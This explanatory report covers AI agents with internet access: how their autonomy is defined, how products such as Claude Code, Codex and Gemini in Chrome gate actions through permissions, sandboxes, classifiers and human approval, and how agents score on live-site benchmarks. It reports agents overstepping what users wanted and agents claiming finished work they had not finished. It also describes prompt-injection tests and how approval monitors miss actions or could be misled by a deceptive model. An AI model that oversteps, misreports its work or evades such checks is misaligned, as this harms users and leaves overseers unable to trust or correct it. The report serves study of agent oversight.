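# The limited autonomy of AI systems with internet access, and how it is measured

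## What an AI agent with internet access is, and four things meant by its autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools: it takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. On the internet, those tools can include a search engine, a web browser, an email account, a command line and a payment card. Developers and researchers often rank agents by how "autonomous" they are. The word has at least four meanings: the systems an agent can reach, the work it can accomplish, the freedom people give it to act unsupervised, and its pursuit of aims that nobody gave it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework written mostly by engineers at ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that discussions of autonomy often confuse what a system can do with what its owners should permit. Confusing the meanings makes autonomy harder to measure,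 because an agent can score high on one of the four and low on the rest.

"Agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two developers' definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses the user's absence. Anthropic's is "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which stresses who picks the steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the loop as the test, so a system without one is not an agent.

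### The loop

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find a room for a dinner for thirty, compare prices and book the best one within a budget. The model produces only text. Some of that text can be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a web search for private dining rooms in a certain city. The harness, the software around the model, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then makes another call, perhaps to open the first venue's page, which the harness also runs. After many calls, the model has prices for several rooms, fills in a booking form and writes the manager a closing message. The loop ends because that message contains no tool call.

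Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's program runs most tools, and Anthropic's servers run a few, including web search. In both cases, ordinary software outside the model carries out the action, and a developer can set limits there without changing the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. It defines a turn as everything from the user's message to the agent's closing message, which could include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's developer documentation uses "turn" for a single pass around the loop, so the two companies' turn counts are not comparable. At each pass, the harness sends the conversation so far back to the model, and when the text grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns developers that this step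 may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation. If the manager's first message ruled out venues without a lift, that condition could disappear halfway through the search.

The user sets the agent's goal, though the developer has usually added standing instructions that the model reads first. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. An event-planning agent, for example, would become a second agent's user if it asked that agent to find a venue.

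The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool. The developer can also cap the number of passes or the money spent, block a tool, or make the harness wait for a person's approval before certain calls. Anthropic says that without limits, the loop runs until the model finishes, which can take a long time on an open-ended request. Spending can slightly exceed a cap because the software checks it only after each response arrives.

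Refusing a single call restricts the agent less than stopping the loop does. The harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If a manager blocks payment on one site, for example, the agent might next draft an email asking the venue to hold the room.

### Four quantities in one errand

**Access** is the set of systems and tools the agent can reach, which here means the browser, the manager's inbox and the company card. Developers narrow it by leaving tools out or by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. The isolation can be partial. Bolin writes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the built-in tool for running commands, and that tools users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

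**Capability** is what the agent can accomplish when nobody helps or stops it, in this case booking the right room on the right date within the budget. Reid and colleagues distinguish success under given conditions from reliability, which is repeated success. An agent that books correctly seven times in ten has shown some capability, but most managers would not consider it reliable enough to give it the card.

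**Granted autonomy** is how much the agent may do without a person approving or stepping in. The manager might choose to confirm every click, only the payment, or nothing.

**Independent goal pursuit** is action towards an aim that did not come from a user, the developer or the task. A possible example is an agent that kept steering bookings towards one hotel chain, to the manager's disadvantage, when nothing in its instructions, its search results or its developer's intentions explained why. Choosing an expensive room after misreading a price list would not count, and neither would inventing intermediate steps, since those steps still work towards the dinner. Even paying without the required consent could be a clumsy attempt to achieve the manager's goal.

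Any one of these can be high while the other three are low. For example, only access is high when a weak model can use the inbox, the browser and the card but the manager confirms each action. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) show part of this pattern. They could send email, run commands and manage files, but the researchers judged that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. That put them at level 2 on the scale from 0 to 5 in Mirsky (2025), *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, where an agent at level 3 must notice such situations and hand control to a person.

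An agent can have high capability without the other kinds of autonomy, as when a strong model works in a sandbox on a copy of a booking site and a person approves each call. Zheng and colleagues compare this to an employee who is fully able to do a job but still needs a signature first. They rated their own company's data-engineering agent at a high capability level and deliberately held it to a lower level of permission.

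The example for independent goal pursuit has to be hypothetical. If the agent with the unexplained preference for one hotel chain could only read web pages, did that badly, and had every step reviewed by the manager, it would book nothing but would still be pursuing an aim nobody gave it.

An agent can also have granted autonomy without the other kinds. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of sums without supervision.

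Some of the confusion about whether agents have their own aims dates back to at least the 1990s. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions of an agent from computer science. Among them, Franklin and Graesser (1997) define an autonomous agent as one that acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) describes agents as acting to "meet their design objectives". Current surveys of products tend to be closer to Wooldridge's view. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop "rather than independent volition". A high autonomy rating in that index is therefore no evidence that a product has aims of its own.

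### Agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues use the calculator agent to distinguish agency from autonomy, which much of the literature treats as synonyms. Agency is the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which they define broadly as any impetus for action. In practice, agency grows with the range of tools the agent has. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without its user's involvement. The calculator agent has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

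Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn the distinction into two axes of five levels each. On their agency axis, an agent that only reasons over text supplied to it is at level 1. The dinner agent would be at level 3 if it read venues' websites, at level 4 if it placed a provisional hold that anyone can cancel, and at level 5 if it paid a deposit that is hard to recover. The manager's approval does not lower the deposit's level, because who authorised an action does not affect whether someone can undo it.

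Two of their example configurations are each high on one axis and low on the other. The "supertool" can update official records or send formal notices, but a person triggers every step. The "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings, but it cannot alter any system of record. Safin and Balta consider both workable under strict regulation. They think an agent high on both axes, filing contracts from start to finish without individual sign-off, faces the greatest barriers, because people have fewer chances to correct it and it has to handle everything within its reach on its own. So although the axes are defined separately, anyone deploying an agent sensibly has to consider them together.

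### Two ways to build a scale

Levels of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and on to the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which take their names from the user's role. Applied to the dinner, they look like this:

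1. **Operator.** The manager plans and drives the work. The agent searches or summarises when called on.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and both work. The manager can edit the plan and take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks the manager about preferences, such as whether location matters more than price. The manager can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over directly.
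4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the manager only to get past an obstacle: a login, a missing card number, a payment that needs consent.
5. **Observer.** The agent makes every decision. The manager can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues show that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, using an example in which the model, tools and environment stay the same across all five levels. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except in closed environments such as a sandbox and for tasks where human intervention would make the result worse. Safin and Balta use the same scale, but at their level 5 the human monitors the agent and can intervene to correct it, whereas at Feng and colleagues' level 5 the user can only switch it off.

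Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead rate autonomy by what a system can do without outside direction. Their scale, adapted from the levels of driving automation, runs from A.0 to A.5. At A.1, a system can carry out a single automated task, and at A.2 it can carry out a range of them with a person ready to take control. At A.3, it can do most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4, it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it can do everything with no oversight.

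A better model can reach a higher level on this scale with no change in anyone's permissions, whereas the level on the user-role scale changes only when someone redesigns the interaction. The level numbers also differ between the scales. Staufer and colleagues, one of whom led the work on the user-role scale, match A.3 to level 2 of that scale.

Each approach has a gap. Zheng and colleagues fault the user-role scale for offering no explicit way to assess what an agent can do or what its actions might cause, and they use separate scales for capability and permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording mixes ability with supervision, so it is unclear where a very able agent under close supervision belongs. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls, with systems that create and run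 new code at the top. That criterion leaves out whether a person checks the code before it runs.

A single level on any of these scales leaves out a lot about a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same autonomy level, A.3, to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, equipped with tools. AlphaGo affects only a simulated board, has one goal and plays one game, while Claude could operate a computer and pursue several objectives across different fields. They differ by two levels on each of the paper's other dimensions, which are effect on the environment, complexity of goals, and generality.

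The level can also change during a task. The dinner agent might work at level 5 while it compares prices with nobody watching, then drop to level 4 when it stops for consent before paying. The difference in risk between those levels may be very small. Feng and colleagues point out that if an agent can earn revenue once a user clicks "approve", its risk is close to that of an agent that needs no click. If a manager approves every request without reading it, there is no difference.

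### What kind of measurement bears on each

Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 fields for each product, including tools, approval requirements and sandboxing, from public sources and correspondence with developers. They did not test the agents, so the entries describe access and permissions as developers present them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from millions of interactions between people and agents to examine granted autonomy, or how much freedom users actually give agents.

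Developers are free to set an agent's level of autonomy, so a capability benchmark cannot reveal it. Feng and colleagues therefore propose a third method, the "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a standby user helps, at first only with approvals, then with advice, then with more, until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its level. But the result still depends on capability, because a stronger model needs less help and so earns a higher level, even if its developer has changed nothing about when it must ask. The result is better read as the least supervision an agent can succeed with than as the freedom it has.

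| Quantity | In the dinner example | Kind of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the agent open the site, send email and use the card? | Inventories of tools, credentials and network permissions; tests of whether a sandbox holds |
| Capability | Does the right room get booked with no help? | Success rates on set tasks, with repeated trials for reliability; the length of task an agent can finish |
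| Granted autonomy | Which steps wait for the manager? | Permission settings and approval rules; records of real use |
| Independent goal pursuit | Does the agent act for an aim nobody gave it? | Tests where the given goal and another aim call for different actions; study of logs and written reasoning |

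## How products limit what an agent may do

Companies that sell AI agents restrict them at several points between the model's output and the outside world. Sending an email is a useful example because the email can carry private data and nobody can reliably recall it. Suppose a software company lets an agent answer billing queries, and a customer complains that she was charged twice. The agent looks up her account, writes an apology that includes her address and recent invoices, and requests a tool call to send it.

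### One email through six layers

The first limit is the model's training. Developers train models to decline some requests and to check with the user before risky steps, so the model may never request the call. The model also has more information than most later layers, since its input includes the complaint, the account record and its instructions. But training only makes bad actions rarer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might still take a dangerous action. It might take more initiative than the user would approve, misjudge how far the effects reach, follow instructions that an attacker planted in its input (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this last one in practice. Adding invoices that the customer never asked for would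 be too much initiative.

Training alone can do a lot to protect agents against prompt injection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With Claude Code's permission checks bypassed, a setup evaluators sometimes use, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The attackers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model, and the tests left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, so the gap may not hold in ordinary use.

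If the model requests the call, the harness checks it against a list of permission rules. Each rule matches the tool's name, and sometimes its inputs, and either allows the call, blocks it or makes the harness ask a person. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a rule that blocks a tool applies in every mode of Claude Code, including the one that skips nearly all other checks. But a rule that allows the email tool allows bad emails as well as good ones. People also write rules too broadly. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Many of those rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice permits almost anything.

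A sandbox restricts which files and network connections an agent can use, regardless of the agent's purpose. If the billing agent tried to send its email by running a script, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would by default block the script's network access until someone approved it. An owner can also allow connections only to named sites. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a policy for the company's own use, with approval required for unfamiliar sites. But once the mail provider is on the permitted list, the agent can send any message through it. The company using the billing agent may also have connected its email account as a separate tool that the Codex sandbox does not cover, in which case these limits would not apply.

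A safeguard classifier can examine the message itself. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to approve a call, and the results of earlier calls because they could contain planted instructions. By default, the classifier blocks sensitive details in messages to other people unless the user authorised those details for that recipient. If the manager wrote only "answer the billing queries", the classifier would probably block this email.

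With the earlier results removed, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the customer's email address or made it up. Anthropic also found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent.

If a rule or the product's settings require human approval, the harness next shows a person the proposed email and waits for a decision. That person may know facts that no software layer has, such as that the customer is suing the company. This check fails when the prompt leaves out important information or the person approves the email without reading it.

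A log cannot stop an agent from sending an email, but it lets someone find out later what the agent sent and who approved it. Logs can lack detail, however. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex can export records of prompts, approval decisions and tool results, but the export is off by default. Even when it is on, Codex redacts the text of users' prompts unless the owner chooses otherwise. An investigator could therefore find the approval but not the instruction that led to it.

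### Three products' settings

Claude Code has six permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent can read files without asking but needs approval for most edits, commands and network use. One mode pre-approves file edits, another limits the agent to planning, and a third allows only tools on a fixed list. In auto mode, a classifier makes most approval decisions. The last mode bypasses nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends using it only inside an isolated environment.

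Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. A project's own settings file cannot switch on auto mode or the bypass. This matters because people often download projects from strangers.

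In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox mode limits what commands can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask permission. By default, Codex can work freely inside the project folder without network access, and it asks before going beyond those limits. These requests go to the user unless the user turns on Auto-review, which sends eligible ones to a second agent. Auto-review never examines actions that stay inside the sandbox, and some requests, such as those to operate another application on the computer, still go to the user. The settings change quickly. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a blog post from late August, records that OpenAI had retired the "untrusted" approval policy, under which Codex could run only known-safe read commands without asking.

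Browser agents raise a different problem because they can work on sites where the user is signed in. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that first shows the user a plan. The agent "aims to" ask again before sending communications, submitting forms or changing the user's data, and it may hand control to the user to complete a payment. A second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The technology site 9to5Google reports that this model receives only metadata about the action, to prevent web page text from corrupting it, and that repeated rejections return control to the user. Google does not guarantee any of these safeguards. It calls the user's monitoring the most important protection and holds the user responsible for the agent's mistakes, including purchases.

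| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | Auto mode | Free work in the project folder, no network | User approves a plan |
| The customer email | Classifier reviews it | Approval if the tool's labels or settings require it | Product aims to ask the user |
| Automated checker | On in auto mode | Optional | Checks each proposed action |
| When the checker keeps refusing | User takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | Run stops | Control returns to the user |

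Some earlier browser agents made the user watch them work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* says that the Atlas browser would pause on sensitive sites, such as banks', to make sure the user was watching. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's cloud browser for ChatGPT can keep working after the user closes the computer, but it pauses when it needs a sign-in, information or confirmation. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that permission to visit a site is separate from permission to act there, so a user who allows a restaurant's site still has to confirm the booking.

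### What the 2025 AI Agent Index recorded

These companies publish more about their controls than most. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues gathered 95 candidate products, partly through searches run by language models, and kept the 30 that met their criteria at the end of 2025. An agent had to work at level 2 (collaborator) or higher on the user-role scale, make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely specified tasks. It also needed some sign of influence, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The public had to be able to use it for general purposes without programming skills. The index covers 12 chat applications with tools (including Claude Code), 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise workflow agents.

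Seven of the index's authors coded the products. Each coded certain categories of question for all 30 products, and a second author reviewed every entry. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were much more common on safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Only four products came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four sent substantive comments.

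One set of entries covers approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. "None found" in that set means the company has published nothing on the subject, so the product may still have a stop button. A documented stop can also do less than users expect. According to Google's help page, pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel halts the browsing, but Gemini Spark, an assistant that can use the browser, may continue the task through a remote browser or another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a different Stop button in Spark's text box.

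Enterprise agents are hard to place at a single level of autonomy because people are much more involved in designing them than in running them. Most of these products are workflow builders, in which an employee lays out the steps, places agent actions among them, and makes nearly every decision at that stage. Once the workflow is live, a new complaint might start it with nobody present. The owner of a billing agent could check twenty emails by hand while building it and never read the next thousand. The index also describes the most capable version a customer could readily set up, so a company may have given its own agent much less freedom than its entry describes.

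### Why approving every step works poorly

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, compared with 93% in an earlier count. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to read some requests much more closely than others.

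Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length.

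The comparison favours a product that Anthropic sells. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people with something to lose might read more carefully. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, though, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Frequent approval prompts also lead people to remove the checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Codex users likewise switch to full access or write very broad rules to avoid being interrupted. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, manual approval would have interrupted a person 720 times.

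Fewer prompts would not solve the problem if people cannot find errors when they do look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of Magentic-UI, a research agent that uses a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and see a running record of its steps.

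In the first study, employees of a large technology firm supervised three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together failed one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to list a site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. Participants found the log long, repetitive and hard to resume reading after looking away.

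The researchers then tried three kinds of summary on finished tasks. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. A specification worked best. The third study used a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right.

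Each study had twelve participants, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The later studies also had people check answers to questions, not approve dangerous commands. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a clearer approval screen would be enough. A neat summary of the billing agent's work might lead a manager to approve the email faster without making her more likely to notice the wrong invoice.

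### Letting a second model approve

Automated approval reduces interruptions. In OpenAI's sample, Auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests. After 4 of the 7 denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked a person.

The checkers miss some harmful actions even in their makers' own tests. At launch, Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In OpenAI's test, Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases of an agent going beyond what its user wanted. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that even the favourable result from the tester study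 leaves 11% of dangerous commands unblocked.

Outside researchers found much higher miss rates. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on actions that went beyond the user's request. When the researchers tested ten model settings with the same procedure, the checkers missed between 29% and 87% of those actions. Even the best setting blocked 30% of the actions that users had authorised. These cases depend on what the user permitted, which is probably harder to judge than whether a command is plainly dangerous.

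A stronger model did not fix this. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's checker, misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused to do the more careful second stage of checking, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 actions in a separate set of 224 authorised ones, up from 23. More context did not reduce misses overall. The checkers did better when the request spelled out what it authorised, which fits Anthropic's finding that its classifier mostly errs in judging consent.

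A checker can also interpret the user's request correctly and still miss the harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested, but a deployment tool also overwrote the project's source code in one case and a database update also deleted three tables in the other. The researchers' alternative runs the command in a sandbox first and gives the checker a short report of what changed, at a cost of about 1.9 cents per task. This suits files and databases better than the customer email, whose harm depends on what the recipient does with it.

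Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Testers found ways to mislead it, and a deceptive model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

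### Extending autonomy as reliability is shown

People can give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, much as a manager does with a new employee, instead of approving every action themselves or leaving all approval to a model. Trębacz and colleagues want agents eventually to have the same permissions as employees. In April 2026 they wrote that this was not yet possible but might be as soon as late 2026.

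The billing agent's owner might first let it draft emails for a person to send. If the drafts prove reliable, the agent could send routine replies itself, while refunds and messages containing personal data still go to a person. Current products already allow part of this. ChatGPT's users can permit one website at a time, and Claude Code's owners can list the systems they trust and the actions that should never be allowed.

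It is hard to decide what counts as proof that an agent is reliable. If a person carefully checks 100 of its emails and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that sends 1,000 emails a month could therefore send up to about 30 bad ones. Detecting rare but serious errors requires far more checking. The results also apply only to the agent as tested, because a new model or new tools could change how it behaves.

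A history of approvals is especially weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Users who approve 97% of prompts would give almost any agent a good record, and 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The owner of an agent that emails customers would learn more by checking a random sample of sent emails against the customers' accounts.

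## How well agents complete tasks on live websites

In August 2026 Decodo, a company that sells proxy servers and web-scraping tools, published a scorecard rating 45 agents on ten functions, such as filling in forms or working across several tabs, with up to two points for each. Claude for Chrome and Amazon's Nova Act tied for first with 18 out of 20 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*). Agents scored lowest on purchases, averaging 0.43 out of 2. According to TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, they could often reach the checkout but not complete the purchase.

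Decodo compared vendors' documentation with practical tests, so a score of 18 reflects the range of functions an agent offers, not a 90% task completion rate. The unfinished purchases would be failures of capability only if the model misread the page. The product might instead leave payment to the user, or the shop might have blocked automated browsers.

### How an agent reads a page and acts on it

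*WebFovea* (2026) distinguishes two main kinds of browser agent. A vision-based agent receives a screenshot, and the model replies with an action and a position, such as a click 210 pixels from the left and 237 from the top. A DOM-based agent, named after the browser's internal model of a page, receives a numbered list of buttons, links and fields, and the model picks a number. Some agents combine the two methods by drawing labels on the screenshot.

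Each view of the page can leave out something the agent needs. Plain text is compact, which suits an agent that reads many pages, but *Web$hell* (2026) points out that extracting the text can discard the details needed to operate buttons and input fields. A full browser view keeps those controls, but it is long, noisy, and takes up much of the text a model can handle at once. A list of elements misses whatever a site draws as a picture. Excel for the web draws much of its interface this way, so a program cannot read the grid from the page's code. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) compared agents with and without screenshots and found that tasks involving visual or spatial reasoning were often unsolvable from the page's structure alone.

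Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, argues that website owners can make pages easier for agents to use by following accessibility standards, which exist for people with disabilities. Zecchini began this research in November 2025 and warns that a current model might pass a scenario that failed that December.

The best models now make few mistakes with the mouse and keyboard. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents that could use only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Claude Opus 5.5 and four other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models audited. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the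 work as done and mentioned no limitation.

Longer requests give an agent more conditions to lose track of. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks, many from people's real browsing histories, with instructions averaging 272 words. In one task, the agent must make a spreadsheet of exactly ten knee surgeons in New York, check that each surgeon's own profile page mentions the right operations, and leave each page open in a tab. Claude Opus 4.6 met an average of 69% of the requirements per task, but met all of them in only 44.5% of tasks.

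Agents also misjudge when to stop. In six of the twelve runs where Opus 4.6 scored zero, it kept gathering information until it ran out of steps and never produced the document. GPT-5.4 more often wrote a detailed and correct plan but quit after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser.

### What the scores measure

Placing an order is harder to test than looking up a price, because an order has consequences. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) safely tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, including buying goods, booking appointments and applying for jobs. A person first completed each task and identified the network request that would make it final. When an agent sent the same request, software recorded its contents and blocked it before it reached the site. An AI judge then compared the agent's run with the person's and decided whether the agent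 had passed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, 33.3%, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sixty-eight of the tasks were not completed by any of the eight models. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the runs and might have favoured its own, but a human reviewer passed slightly more of Sonnet's runs, 34.6%.

Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation screen but failed to submit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* that Sonnet 4.6 made 121 correct browser actions during a purchase, then stopped halfway through typing the street address. GPT-5.4 put a McDonald's order in a basket, declared both items correct and never placed the order.

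An agent can submit a form with the wrong contents, and a user would probably prefer an abandoned order to one sent to the wrong address. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard, which covers a newer set of 130 tasks, scores submission and correctness separately. One model, Owl Alpha, sent the right kind of final request in 63 tasks, but the judge confirmed that the contents matched the user's instructions in only 24.

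Late-2026 models do much better on the tests for which they have scores. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% on the office tasks, losing most of the remaining points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop workflows, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, but OpenAI notes that Anthropic's report on that model used modified tasks and grading, so the figures may not be comparable.

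| Tester | Tasks | Judging | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 52 office tasks in live web applications | A program checks the saved files and gives partial credit | 98%, three late-2026 models |
| OpenAI | The part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access | Partial credit | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Jang and colleagues | 200 long tasks on live sites, mostly research and comparison | An AI judge checks each requirement, and all must pass | 44.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
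| Zhang and colleagues | 153 orders, bookings and forms on live sites | An AI judge compares the run with a person's | 33.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The two lowest scores in the table belong to models from early 2026. Steel.dev's leaderboards for other tests include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but Sonnet 4.6 still leads its ClawBench ranking, apparently because nobody has submitted a newer model. The 33.3% ClawBench score therefore probably understates what current agents can do. Step limits also affect scores. With a cap of 100 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy *Odysseys* tasks but only 11% of the hard ones. It completed many more tasks when the researchers doubled the cap.

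Clicking through pages is also expensive. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code on the same office files, the top models scored two to three points higher, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. An agent ordering from a shop often has to use a browser, because the shop offers only a website.

### Why copied sites often give higher scores

Many benchmarks use copies of websites, which researchers can reset after every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 75% of attempts on REAL, a set of tasks on clones of popular sites, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, succeeded less than half as often on ClawBench, which uses live websites.

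A copied shop stays the same from one run to the next, and the people running it have no reason to block bots. On a live shop's site, the layout can change, different visitors may see different versions, a pop-up may cover the page, or the agent may have to log in again. The tasks in the two benchmarks also differ, so these conditions may not account for the whole gap.

Agents do well on live sites when they mostly have to find information. Steel.dev lists top scores of 99% on WebVoyager and 97% on Online-Mind2Web, two live-site benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues classify as testing only reading. Much of the difficulty seems to come from tasks that change something on a site, where validation rules, accounts and bot defences matter more.

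Live scores can also be too high. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) reran WebVoyager's 643 tasks on static copies, and five small models scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower than their developers had reported for the live version. In some cases, the agent reported success but the copied site's database showed an empty basket or an unsubmitted booking. A judge that checks only screenshots can miss this and may reward an agent for a persuasive closing message. Testers can check the database of a copied site, but they rarely have access to a real shop's.

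### Forty steps at 98%

Even a reliable agent can fail often if a task has many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, the task takes 40 steps, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

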